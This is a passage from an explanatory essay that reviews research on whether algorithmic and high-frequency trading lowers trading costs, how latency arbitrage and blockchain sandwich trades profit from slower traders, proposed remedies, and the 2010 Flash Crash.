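where σ is the volatility of the share and τ is how long the quote stands unchanged. For a $50 share with a volatility of 2% per trading day, a quote left alone for a minute gives away about 2 cents per share. At one second the figure is about a quarter of a cent, and at one millisecond it is less than a hundredth of a cent. A person who needs a minute to change a quote therefore can't afford to offer a half-spread of 1 cent, but a fast program can.

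By the same reasoning, speed can also hurt investors. If the traders who pick off outdated quotes become faster than the market makers, the market makers have to widen their spreads to protect themselves. The race between the two sides is also costly. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether faster algorithms make trading cheaper.

### New York's automatic quotes

Algorithmic trading grew in the early 2000s while spreads fell, but much else also changed, including the minimum price step, which US exchanges cut to one cent in 2001. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) therefore uses a 2003 change at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) that affected algorithms in some shares and not in others.

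Until then, each share's *specialist*, the exchange's official market maker for it, had published the best bid and ask by hand. The exchange replaced this with autoquote, software that updated the quote whenever the order book changed. Algorithms could then see the available prices much sooner. Six large shares got autoquote on 29 January 2003, more than 200 followed over the next two months, and the rest got it on 27 May. On any day between those dates, researchers could compare shares that had autoquote with shares still waiting for it, which removes the effect of anything that moved the whole market.

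The 2008 working-paper version covers 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003. Nobody could see which orders came from programs, so Hendershott and colleagues used the number of electronic messages (orders, cancellations and trade reports) relative to trading volume as a proxy for algorithmic trading. Among the largest fifth of companies, message traffic rose by about 50% as autoquote arrived. The quoted half-spread fell by 0.50 basis points, against a five-year average of 5.31, and the effective half-spread fell by 0.17, against an average of 3.67. The fall in the effective half-spread saves about 78 cents on 1,000 shares at the group's average price of $45.90, which is small for one investor but adds up across a whole exchange.

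The amount on offer at the best price also fell, but not by enough to cancel the benefit of narrower spreads for most larger traders. Hendershott and colleagues estimated that when algorithmic trading increased enough to narrow the quoted spread by 10%, this amount fell by about 4%.

More accurate published quotes would not explain why the measured effective spread narrowed after autoquote either, because they should have widened it. Suppose the published quotes are $50.00 and $50.04, and somebody offers to sell at $50.03. A buyer who takes that offer before the quotes are updated pays 1 cent above the old mid-price of $50.02, but 1.5 cents above the correct one of $50.015.

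The realised spread rose for large and medium-sized companies, which surprised Hendershott and colleagues, who had expected algorithms to force market makers to accept less. Price impact fell by more than the realised spread rose, so market makers were losing much less to better-informed traders and keeping part of the saving. The specialists' share of trading in the largest companies fell, so the gain probably went to other firms. Hendershott and colleagues suggest that good algorithms take time to build, so the few firms that already had them faced little competition at first. Investors still benefited, but by less than they would have in a fully competitive market.

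For the smaller companies, the estimated effect of algorithmic trading on spreads was not statistically significant. Most of these companies switched on the same final day, which left few comparisons, so the study can't distinguish a small effect from none.

A broader analysis in the same paper, covering 943 shares from 2001 to 2005, shows why the staggered start matters. Spreads were narrower when a share had more algorithmic trading, but wider once Hendershott and colleagues removed changes common to the whole market. Charts of falling spreads and rising algorithmic trading are therefore poor evidence that one caused the other.

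### Whether prices became more accurate

Low trading costs are of limited use if prices are wrong. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) splits each price into a permanent part, which reflects information, and a temporary error. If a fund's large sale pushes a share from $50.00 to $49.90 and there is no bad news, the 10-cent drop is a temporary error, and a program that buys at $49.90 helps correct it. If instead the company is now worth less, a program that sells at $50.00 helps the price reach its new level.

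A 2013 working paper uses Nasdaq records for 120 stocks from 2008 and 2009, in which the exchange marked the trades of 26 high-frequency firms. These firms accounted for about 42% of trading in large companies and 18% in small ones. Overall, they traded in the direction of permanent price changes and against temporary pricing errors, including on the most volatile 10% of days. In large companies, $10,000 of unexpected net buying by these firms was associated with a permanent price rise of 0.21 basis points.

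The firms did this mainly with market orders, often trading against out-of-date quotes. Brogaard and colleagues accept that this imposes costs on other investors, and that they can't tell from their data how those investors would have traded in a market without high-frequency firms. The firms' information predicted price changes less than three or four seconds ahead. In 2009 the economist Paul Krugman doubted that placing orders a thirtieth of a second sooner helped direct capital to better uses. His doubt applies mainly to getting news into prices slightly earlier. Correcting temporary pricing errors has a more obvious benefit, because a fund loses less on a large sale if other traders buy when its selling has pushed the price too low.

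The revenue estimates fit the argument about competition. High-frequency firms earned about 43 cents per $10,000 traded, before paying for technology and staff. On trades where they had posted the quote, they would have lost money without Nasdaq's rebate of about a quarter of a cent per share. Brogaard and colleagues read this as a sign that competition had led the firms to pass some of the rebate on to investors through narrower spreads.

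Currency data have an advantage because the trading platform recorded whether a person or a computer entered each order. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2014) studied trading in three currency pairs from 2003 to 2007. Over that period, the share of trading volume with a computer on at least one side rose from almost nothing to about 60% for euro–dollar and dollar–yen and 80% for euro–yen.

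One measure of price accuracy is how often the exchange rates between the euro, the dollar and the yen contradict one another. If a euro costs $1.30 and a dollar costs 110 yen, a euro should cost 143 yen. A trader who can buy one for 142.90 yen can exchange it for dollars, then exchange those for yen, and keep 0.10 yen. Algorithmic trading made these gaps rarer, mostly because computers traded against the human quotes that had created them. Price changes over a few seconds also became harder to predict from earlier ones, and this improvement came mainly from quotes that computers had posted.

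The 2012 draft also tests Hall's worry that programs will become alike. Traders who follow the same strategy want to buy and sell at the same times, so they rarely trade with one another. If computers posted half the quotes and sent half the market orders, random pairing would match computer with computer in a quarter of trades. Computers actually traded with each other much less often than they would have under random pairing, so their strategies were more similar than human traders' were. Chaboud and colleagues found no sign that this similarity made the market worse, "at least not on average". Similar strategies could still cause trouble on unusual days.

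### More volatility, and less help for small companies

In *Algorithmic trading and market quality*, Boehmer, Fong and Wu (2020) asked whether these results hold outside the largest American shares and currencies. They covered 42 stock markets in 37 countries from 2001 to 2011, with more than 21,000 companies in an average year. Their equivalent of autoquote was *co-location*, which lets trading firms place their computers next to the exchange's. Exchanges in 22 of the markets introduced it during the period, and the researchers compared the year before with the year after.

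Where co-location increased algorithmic trading, spreads narrowed and future prices became harder to predict from past ones, a standard sign of efficiency. A one-standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading reduced effective spreads by 0.7 standard deviations. Institutional investors' execution shortfalls also fell. Narrower spreads alone would not guarantee this, because a fund could pay less on every small trade and still lose more overall if fast traders detected its order and moved the price against it.

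Boehmer and colleagues found, however, that volatility rose whether they measured it over 10 minutes, 30 minutes or a whole day. This is the clearest support for the prediction of average harm, though more volatility isn't always bad, because prices that react faster to news also move more sharply. They therefore compared shares with equally efficient prices and equal spreads, and separately allowed for company news. Volatility still rose. In almost every market, on days when algorithmic trading was associated with higher volatility, it was also associated with wider spreads. They concluded that much of the extra volatility was probably undesirable, though they could not identify its cause.

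Other studies reached different results on volatility. Hagströmer and Nordén (2013) found that high-frequency market makers reduced it in a sample of 30 Stockholm shares, and Chaboud and colleagues found no evidence that algorithms made exchange rates excessively volatile. The results may differ because the Stockholm finding concerns market makers, whereas a count of messages covers all kinds of algorithms.

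Small companies fared worse than large ones. In the international sample, effective spreads fell only about half as much for small companies. Their share prices became hardly more efficient, institutions' savings on trading their shares were not statistically significant, and by most measures their volatility rose more. Competition may explain part of this, because market making is easier in a share that trades constantly, so more firms are likely to compete for the business.

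In 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange stopped collecting orders into frequent auctions and began to process each one on arrival, which gives fast programs more chances to act. Aldridge reports a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues in which small and medium-sized companies gained the most. Their shares became more liquid and their prices more efficient, while the prices of large companies became only marginally more efficient. But faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in the smaller companies lost more. The study shows that a market can improve by the usual measures while some investors do worse, but it doesn't isolate the effect of algorithms, because the exchange changed its rules for everyone.

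### Canada's fee on messages

A Canadian rule change tested the opposite case, in which algorithms do less. On 1 April 2012, the national regulator began charging traders by the number of messages they sent. This affected high-frequency market makers most, because they constantly cancel and replace their quotes. If these firms had been making the market worse, trading costs should have fallen when they cut back.

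Trading costs rose. Malinova, Park and Riordan analysed the change in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (2013) and later revised their estimates in *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*

| After the fee | 2013 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Trades, quotes and cancellations | Down 30% | Down 30% |
| Bid-ask spreads across the market | Up 9% | Up 13% |
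| Cost of immediate trades for retail investors | No change | Up 9% |
| Cost of immediate trades for institutions | Up | Up almost 29% |

Both versions report that spreads widened and institutions paid more. The effect on retail investors is less certain, since it appears in only one version. Korajczyk and Murphy (2019) studied the same fee in *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* and estimated that high-frequency firms' messages fell by about 20%.

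The Canadian results are good evidence that high-frequency *market makers* reduce trading costs. They are much less informative about firms that profit by trading against other people's quotes, because those firms can send far fewer messages per trade.

### Less reason to do research

Spreads and short-term efficiency describe how well prices reflect information that somebody has already found. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Deter Information Acquisition?*, Weller (2018) studied whether investors still look for new information. According to Boehmer and colleagues' summary, the paper found that algorithmic trading can make prices less informative because investors gather less information.

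An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A fund spends $200,000 on studying a company and concludes that its shares, now at $50, are worth $52. It buys 200,000 of them. If it pays $50.50 on average, it gains $300,000, which more than covers the research. But if programs detect the buying and push the average price up to $51.20, the gain is only $160,000, which is less than the research cost. The next time, the fund won't do the research, and the price will stay at $50 until the company publishes its results.

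Weller's finding is therefore compatible with those of Brogaard and colleagues. Prices may absorb public news within seconds but contain less unannounced information. A drop in research would harm the public, because investors use prices to decide which companies to fund, and a 1-cent spread doesn't help them if the price is wrong. However, institutions paid less to trade in the international data, which should make research more profitable. That is an average over all their orders, though, and the orders based on original research may be the ones programs exploit most.

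People also seem to have remained the main source of new information in currency markets. In the 2012 draft by Chaboud and colleagues, trades initiated by people explained more of the variation in exchange rates than trades initiated by computers. If programs depend this much on human research, discouraging it could eventually make the prices they trade at less accurate.

Very heavy message traffic can also do harm. Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness (2016) found that bursts of extremely active quoting were surprisingly common and coincided with worse liquidity and higher volatility. Some firms may send these bursts deliberately to disguise what they are doing, but ordinary market making can produce them too when many programs update their quotes at once.

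### How far to trust these results

Counting messages is an imperfect way to measure algorithmic trading. The count rises if more firms use algorithms, but also if the same firms divide their orders into smaller pieces. In small companies, it may partly reflect uncertainty, because unsure traders keep changing their orders and make few trades. For most countries, Boehmer and colleagues could count only trades and changes in the best quotes, though in American data this narrower count had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the full one. Nasdaq's list of 26 firms avoids the problems of counting messages but leaves out large banks such as Goldman Sachs, which also traded at high speed.

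The natural experiments are imperfect too. The NYSE gave autoquote first to active shares whose specialists liked new technology. Exchanges also choose when to offer co-location, possibly when trading is already changing. Boehmer and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing whole markets with and without co-location, and found effects in the same direction.

Some of the reassurance comes from people with links to the industry. In *What Do We Know About High-Frequency Trading?*, Jones (2013) concluded that market quality had improved virtually every time a change in market structure led to more high-frequency trading. Jones acknowledged a grant from Citadel, a major high-frequency trader, and also co-wrote the autoquote study that the review covers. This is a reason to check whether the review chose and weighed its studies fairly. It doesn't undermine results that Jones had no part in,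 such as the currency findings, which came from four researchers, two of them at the Federal Reserve.

The dates of the studies are a more serious limitation. The currency data stop at the end of 2007, just before the worst of the financial crisis, and the autoquote study covers eight months in which share prices were mostly rising. Brogaard and colleagues included 2008 and 2009, but their results for even the most volatile days are averages over many hours, which can hide a few minutes in which market makers withdraw. Apart from the Taiwanese study, all of this evidence on trading costs comes from 2012 or earlier, so it provides little information about programs that use reinforcement learning to choose their own actions.

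## Profits taken from slower traders

Trading costs can fall on average while some traders still lose money to faster ones. Misalignment arguments predict this kind of exploitation, and the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence that algorithms harm traders on average. Fast programs profit at slower traders' expense by methods that break no obvious law. On stock exchanges, the cost is about half a basis point of the value traded, which is small for any one investor but adds up to billions of dollars a year. On blockchains, a victim can lose several percent of the value of a single trade.

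### How latency arbitrage works

A latency arbitrage program trades against a quote that public news has just made wrong. In the order book in the first section, somebody offers to sell 400 shares at $50.02. Suppose the seller is a market maker and the shares are in a fund that tracks a stock index.

1. The price of index futures jumps in Chicago, so the fund's shares are now worth $50.06.
2. The market maker and three rival firms see the jump at almost the same moment.
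3. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer. Each rival sends an order to buy the 400 shares at $50.02.
4. The exchange processes the four messages one at a time, in order of arrival.

If the cancellation arrives first, nobody trades. If a rival's order arrives first, the other three messages fail, and that rival buys the shares for 4 cents less than each is worth, gaining $16. Traders call this *sniping*.

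If the four firms are equally fast, the market maker loses three races out of four, so each race costs it $12 on average. If it trades 4,000 shares with ordinary investors between races, it has to charge them an extra 0.3 cents per share to recover the $12, even though they take no part in the races.

### Why competition does not end the race

The rivals in this example have no information that the market maker lacks. In older theories of trading, market makers lose money to people with private information. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that on modern exchanges market makers also lose money on news that everybody sees at once. They blame a rule from the era of human trading, under which the exchange handles messages continuously and one at a time, so somebody always comes first, even if only by a millionth of a second.

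A firm that buys a faster connection wins every race until its rivals buy one too. Each firm's odds then return to one in four, though every firm has paid for a faster connection. No firm can safely opt out, because the others would snipe its quotes. Faster connections don't change the size of the prize, which depends on how often and how far prices jump.

Budish and colleagues studied two products that track the same American share index, a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of a gap between their prices fell from 97 milliseconds to 7. The typical profit from a gap hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. They estimated that trading on these gaps was worth about $75 million a year. Spread Networks spent an estimated $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip for messages between the two cities from 16 milliseconds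 to 13, but microwave links were soon faster.

Competition pushes spreads down towards market makers' costs, which include the losses from being sniped. Competition therefore passes these losses on to investors instead of removing them. In Budish and colleagues' model, all the money that firms spend on speed ultimately comes from investors.

In other models, too, the firms' incentives are wrong, and their programs are aligned with their owners but not with the public. *High-Frequency Trading and Systemic Risk* (Sánchez Serrano, 2021) reviews several. In one, by Hoffmann, slower traders always end up worse off than they would if everyone traded at the same speed. In another, by Biais and colleagues, firms invest too much in speed because they ignore the losses they cause slower investors.

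### What failed orders reveal

Ordinary exchange data can't show these races, because a sniper who arrives too late never changes the order book. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used the full message traffic between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the exchange's replies to orders and cancellations that came too late. The UK's financial regulator had required the exchange to hand over the data.

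The 2021 working-paper version covers about 2.2 billion messages on the 350 largest UK shares, over 43 trading days between August and October 2015. Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when, within a window of at most half a millisecond, at least two traders tried to take or cancel the same quote and at least one succeeded and one failed.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have been that close together. Races took up 0.043 seconds of each share's trading day but accounted for 22% of the trading volume. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order.

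Six firms won 82% of the races, and snipers won about nine races in ten. In 48% of the volume traded in races, one of the six firms took a quote from a trader outside the group. In another 32%, the six traded with each other. Slower traders therefore bore a large part of the losses, but so did some of the fastest firms. The slower traders also include other professionals as well as investors.

An average race was worth about £2, and the winner was losing money a second later in roughly a fifth of races. Aquilina and colleagues expressed the total profit from races as a charge on trading by dividing it by the value of all trades, which gives 0.42 basis points. Dividing it by the value of only the trades outside races gives 0.53 basis points, or 53p on a £10,000 trade. They calculate that ending the races would reduce the cost of immediate trading by 17%.

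The size of these results depends on how strictly one defines a race:

| | Strict definition (50 microseconds) | Main estimate | Loose definition (3 milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trading volume in races | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Charge on all trading | 0.20 basis points | 0.42 basis points | 0.74 basis points |
| Fall in trading costs if races ended | 7% | 17% | 42% |
| Yearly total for shares worldwide, 2018 | $2.3 billion | $4.8 billion | $8.4 billion |

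The first two rows are measurements, but the last two need further assumptions. Nobody has observed London without races, and the 17% figure depends on the assumption that market makers would pass on what they saved. Market makers in New York kept part of the saving, at least at first, when autoquote reduced their losses. The worldwide total applies London's charge to other countries' trading volume without adjusting for differences between markets, such as the number of exchanges that trade the same share. It also leaves out futures, currencies and bonds. The true total could therefore be well above or below $5 billion.

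### What happens around large orders

Programs that detect a fund's large order can make the rest of the order more expensive to complete by trading in the same direction. They could also help by selling to a fund that wants to buy.

Van Kervel and Menkveld (2019), in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, found that fast traders do both. They matched the orders of four large institutional investors in Swedish shares with the trades of ten high-frequency firms, which they could identify because the exchange published the names behind each trade. The paper's 2017 version covers 5,136 orders from 2011 to 2013. The average order was worth $2.2 million and was carried out in 156 trades over a little more than four hours.

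At first, the fast firms took the other side of an order, as a market maker would. If the order was still running after about seven hours, they changed direction. While a fund was buying, for example, they bought back what they had sold to it and then kept buying. Van Kervel and Menkveld also looked at periods with similar market conditions when none of the four investors was trading, and the fast firms did not start trading in the same direction. They most strongly followed the orders that turned out to contain the most information about a share's value. The investors seem to have noticed, because their share of trading volume then dropped by about half.

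When fast firms followed an order one standard deviation more heavily than usual, the order cost the investor $4,480 more, and the firms' gross profit was $850 higher. The extra cost is about 20 basis points of an average order, far more than the charge from latency arbitrage. But van Kervel and Menkveld do not claim that the fast firms caused it. An order based on good information moves the price anyway, and fast firms prefer to follow those orders. The firms' gain was also less than a fifth of the investor's extra cost, so most of the money did not go to them.

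Canada's 2012 fee on messages provides better evidence of cause, because it suddenly made adjusting quotes more expensive for fast market makers. Korajczyk and Murphy, in *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, examined about 1.2 million institutional trades before and after the change. The fixed part of the trading cost, which reflects the spread, rose by about 3 basis points, while the part that grows with the size of the trade fell by about 15%. The two effects cancelled out at about $2 million, where 3 basis points is $600, so smaller institutional trades became more expensive and larger ones cheaper. This is compatible with Malinova and colleagues' finding that institutions paid more on average.

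The benefit went mainly to skilled investors. The size-related cost fell by 28% for traders whose past trades had been the most profitable, and changed little for other groups. Fast market makers therefore seem to make trading cheaper for people with small orders and no special information, and more expensive for people with large, well-informed orders. The investor Warren Buffett has similarly said that big orders have become more costly while small investors have "never had it so good".

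Whether this counts as exploitation is debatable. A fund that knows a share is too cheap makes its profit from the people who sell to it, so a program that takes part of that profit isn't obviously harming the public. The public loses if the fund responds by doing less research, as Weller's findings suggest some investors do.

### Sandwich trades on blockchains

Exploitation is much easier to count on a public blockchain than in London, where researchers needed a regulator's help to see the races. Anyone can look up every completed trade on the blockchain and the account that made it.

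Many blockchain exchanges have no order book. Traders deal with a *pool* of two assets, and a program sets the price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant:

x × y = k.

Suppose a pool holds 100 ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and 1,320 units of some other token, so k is 132,000. A buyer wants to spend 10 ETH on tokens. The pool would then hold 110 ETH and 132,000 / 110 = 1,200 tokens, so the buyer would receive 120 tokens.

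But trades on Ethereum can wait in a public queue, the *mempool*, before they go into a block. A bot that sees the waiting trade can buy just before it and sell just after it, which is a *sandwich trade*:

| Step | ETH in pool | Tokens in pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1,320 | |
| Bot spends 10 ETH | 110 | 1,200 | Bot gets 120 tokens |
| Buyer spends 10 ETH | 120 | 1,100 | Buyer gets 100 tokens |
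| Bot sells 120 tokens | 108.2 | 1,220 | Bot gets 11.8 ETH |

The buyer receives 20 fewer tokens, a loss of 17%, and the bot gains 1.8 ETH. The example excludes fees. Buyers can limit this loss by setting a minimum number of tokens to accept. If this buyer sets a minimum of 118, the bot can spend only about 0.9 ETH before the buyer's trade fails, and its gain shrinks to about 0.18 ETH.

*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a case from 10 May 2025 in which somebody spent 0.83 ETH on a token called RATO. Because a bot had bought first, the buyer got about 157 million tokens, 6% fewer than the 167 million they would otherwise have received. The bot gained about 0.054 ETH, worth $128.

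In a sandwich trade, the bot moves the price against the victim, lets the victim trade at the worse price and then moves it back. Unlike the snipers in London, it doesn't correct an outdated price, and it would have no reason to trade if the victim weren't there. Sandwich trades are therefore the clearest example of a program profiting without providing any service.

### How much the bots have taken

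Sandwich trades became prominent on Ethereum around 2020. They averaged more than 4,400 a day there between October 2022 and September 2024, according to *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering*. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, counted them on six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026, concentrating on trades that were supposed to be protected from such bots:

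| Blockchain | Sandwich trades | Bots | Gross profit | Share of profit spent on fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $383 million | 10% |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $901,000 | 29% |
| Ethereum (private trades) | 30,607 | 7 | $622,000 | 59% |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $3,000 | 20% |
| Arbitrum and Monad | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

They also found 1.79 million sandwiches of public trades on Ethereum, by 195 bots, with a median profit of around $10.

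Victims can lose more than the bots gain. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) studied sandwich attacks on private Ethereum trades in November and December 2024 and estimated that victims lost about $409,000 and attackers made about $294,000.

The counts also involve some judgement, because the blockchain records trades but not motives. A busy trader may happen to buy before a stranger's trade and sell after it. Heimbach and colleagues therefore counted sandwiches only from bots that had made at least 100 of them, most of them profitable, and only if sandwiches made up at least a quarter of the bot's trading. With a threshold of a tenth instead of a quarter, the total for Solana would have been 34.9 million.

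Their data also show how competition between bots affects victims. The Ethereum network occasionally discards a block after broadcasting it, which exposes the private trades inside. Some of these trades then also appear in the public queue, where many bots look for victims. Others are visible only to the few bots that watch discarded blocks.

| Exposed trades | Average gross profit per sandwich | Share spent on fees | Median profit after fees |
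|---|---|---|---|
| Visible only in the discarded block | $271 | 11% | $37.31 |
| Also in the public queue | $203 | 76% | $0.01 |

Where many bots competed, the typical bot kept almost nothing, but gross profit was only about a quarter lower than where there was less competition. Bots spent most of the difference between gross profit and what they kept on fees for a place in the block. The comparison covers fewer than 1,200 sandwiches, and the two groups of trades may differ in other ways. The result still matches Budish and colleagues' argument that competition between snipers uses up their profit without returning it to the people who lost it.

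### The case for the fast traders

Aquilina and colleagues agree with defenders of latency arbitrage that the sums are too small for ordinary households to worry about when they save for retirement. But they add that a handful of firms earn billions of dollars from it and so have a strong incentive to keep the present rules. An investor who loses 53p on a £10,000 trade has little reason to campaign for new ones.

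Defenders also say that human dealers took more. Van Kervel and Menkveld think this quite possible for large orders. Before electronic trading, brokers saw their clients' orders directly, and although the rules forbade them to trade on what they saw, they could tip one another off. Sánchez Serrano notes that the weaknesses associated with high-frequency trading existed before it, though speed may make them worse. Neither source estimates how much human dealers took. The fall in average trading costs is consistent with the claim, but it has other causes too, such as cheaper technology. If the claim is true, automation did not make exploitation worse overall. Even then, investors may not have to accept the exploitation that remains, because different exchange rules might remove it.

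A better defence is that speed makes prices more accurate. A sniper who buys at $50.02 when a share is worth $50.06 helps correct the price, but the market maker was about to correct it anyway. In half of the London races, the winner beat the first loser by less than 50 millionths of a second. Sánchez Serrano describes a study of currency trading by Foucault and colleagues in which more accurate prices came with higher trading costs. Markets were less liquid on days when more of the arbitrage exploited outdated quotes.

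Some races do less harm than others. In about 12% of the London races, the best price had just changed in a way that suggests somebody had posted an unusually attractive offer. An execution algorithm may post such an offer on purpose to sell soon, and a race to accept it completes the sale quickly.

### Remedies on stock exchanges

Budish and colleagues propose *frequent batch auctions*, in which the exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then carry them out together at a single price. Because the exchange would treat those orders as simultaneous, being a millionth of a second faster would hardly matter. In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its offer before the auction. If it didn't, the three rivals would have to outbid one another, which would push the price up to about $50.06, and the market maker would lose almost nothing.

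The evidence on this from real auctions is only indirect. Between 2010 and 2014, Taiwan's stock exchange shortened the interval between its auctions from 25 seconds to 5. Aldridge reports that Twu and Wang found an overall improvement in market quality, with mixed effects on the accuracy of prices. Market quality improved again for smaller companies' shares when Taiwan replaced auctions with continuous trading in 2020. These results count against slow auctions, but even 5 seconds is 50 times as long as the interval Budish and colleagues suggest.

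Some European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. The EU regulator ESMA found in 2019 that 99.9% of the orders in these auctions took their price from another market. Such auctions can protect the traders who use them, but they can't show what would happen if the main market switched to periodic auctions.

Aldridge is sceptical of batch auctions because prices can't respond to news between auctions. In Aldridge's simulation, traders as a group did 52% better on an ordinary exchange, partly because even traders in the greatest hurry had to wait an average of half the interval between auctions. With auctions every tenth of a second, the average wait would be a twentieth of a second, which few investors would notice.

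A *speed bump* is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming messages. The American exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. A delay that applies equally to snipers' orders and market makers' cancellations doesn't change which arrives first, so a speed bump helps only if some quotes can change without waiting. Sánchez Serrano cites a model by Baldauf and Mollner in which delaying everything except cancellations removes the advantage of aggressive fast traders, as batch auctions do. The model supports exempting cancellations in principle, but it doesn't show how much investors on a real exchange would save.

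Canada's message fee is the remedy with the best-measured effects. It made the largest orders cheaper but most other trading more expensive. It was also poorly suited to deterring snipers, because they can send far fewer messages than market makers.

### Hiding trades from the bots

Blockchain users protect themselves mainly by keeping their trades out of the public queue. On Ethereum, they can send a trade privately to the firms that assemble blocks. Around 40% of the victims in *Sandwiched and Silent* switched to private routing within 60 days. Heimbach and colleagues found that the public share of Ethereum trades fell from 60% in mid-2023 to below 20% in mid-2026, and that the number of public sandwiches dropped sharply.

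Private routing seems to work fairly well there. Over the three years, there were 58 sandwiches of public trades for every one by a bot specialising in private trades, even though most trades were private by the end. The comparison slightly overstates how well private routing works, because it leaves out occasional attacks on private trades by bots that mainly attack public ones.

The remaining attacks probably depend on leaks. Some private routing services show a waiting trade to selected bots, which bid for the right to trade immediately after it and share the proceeds with the user. The rules forbid these bots from trading before it, yet 63% of the victims' trades had passed through at least one of these services. One service hid some details of each trade, and another mixed real trades with decoys. A bot that watched both could match the two feeds to identify the real trades. Heimbach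 and colleagues can't prove that the bots got their information this way, but they conclude that a single operator probably ran all seven bots.

Solana has no public queue, and it had by far the most sandwich attacks. Its users' trades go straight to the *validators*, the computers that will produce the next blocks. Until 2025, a small group of validators accounted for a disproportionate share of the attacks, which suggests that some of them were misusing or leaking what they saw. Attacks peaked at about 125,000 a day just before one company closed its temporary public queue. They fell to about 21,000 a day after a final round of validator delistings in October 2025. By then, the victims were concentrated among users of particular trading apps, so the leaks had probably shifted from validators to those apps.

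Arbitrum and Monad had no persistent attackers, although their protections resemble those of Base and Solana. Monad had been running for less than a year. Heimbach and colleagues warn that a count of attacks reflects what attackers do now rather than what the design would allow.

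## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. No news explained the fall or the recovery. Bostrom uses the crash as his example of simple programs interacting in unforeseen ways, and researchers have since examined it almost order by order, so it is a good test of the prediction of runaway feedback.

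### How a fall in prices feeds itself

By the earlier formula, a 1% fall grows to a total of 1/(1 − g) percent if the feedback gain g is below 1, and grows without limit if g is 1 or more. The table follows a 1% shock in both cases, adding the percentages.

| Round of selling | Further fall, g = 0.8 | Total so far | Further fall, g = 1.2 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shock | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
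| 1 | 0.80% | 1.80% | 1.20% | 2.20% |
| 2 | 0.64% | 2.44% | 1.44% | 3.64% |
| 3 | 0.51% | 2.95% | 1.73% | 5.37% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 4.57% | 6.19% | 32.15% |
| Limit | | 5.00% | | None |

The gain is the amount of selling that a 1% fall triggers, multiplied by how far each sale moves the price. Suppose a 1% fall triggers sales of 8,000 futures contracts, and selling 10,000 contracts pushes the price down by 1%. The gain is then 0.8. If half the buyers cancel their orders, selling 5,000 contracts is enough to push the price down by 1%, and the gain doubles to 1.6. A market can therefore enter a runaway fall without anyone becoming more eager to sell.

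Real prices don't fall without limit, because the gain changes as they fall. Automatic sellers run out of things to sell. If the only triggered sales come from stop-loss orders (instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level) for 30,000 contracts, they can push the price down by about 3% in the first market and 6% in the thinner one. Low prices also attract new buyers, though these buyers need time to notice the price and decide that it isn't justified. An exchange can give them that time by halting trading.

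### From 2:32 to 3:08

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that trades only in Chicago and tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis to protect itself, because it makes money on the contracts if the market falls.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, published joint findings in September 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) traces the crash to one large sale in a market already under strain. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) explained that bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers.

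At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. It used an execution algorithm, a kind of program that an investor can choose with "a few clicks on a drop down menu", according to the CFTC. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

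| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:42 | The E-mini begins to fall abruptly; the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies is already 3.9% below the previous day's close |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts remain on the buying side of the E-mini book, under 1% of the amount that morning, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | E-mini trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
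| 2:47 | The Dow reaches 9,872.57, down 9.16% from the previous close |
| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had traded at $39.98 three minutes earlier, change hands for one cent |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its earlier level, and most shares have recovered |

The first buyers were high-frequency traders and other market makers, arbitrage firms, and investors who wanted to hold the contracts. The arbitrage firms bought E-minis and sold shares or index funds, passing the selling on to the stock market. High-frequency firms avoid holding large inventories, so they soon began to sell too. With few other buyers, they sold largely to one another, passing the same contracts back and forth. The official report calls this a "hot-potato" effect. In the 14 seconds before the pause, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

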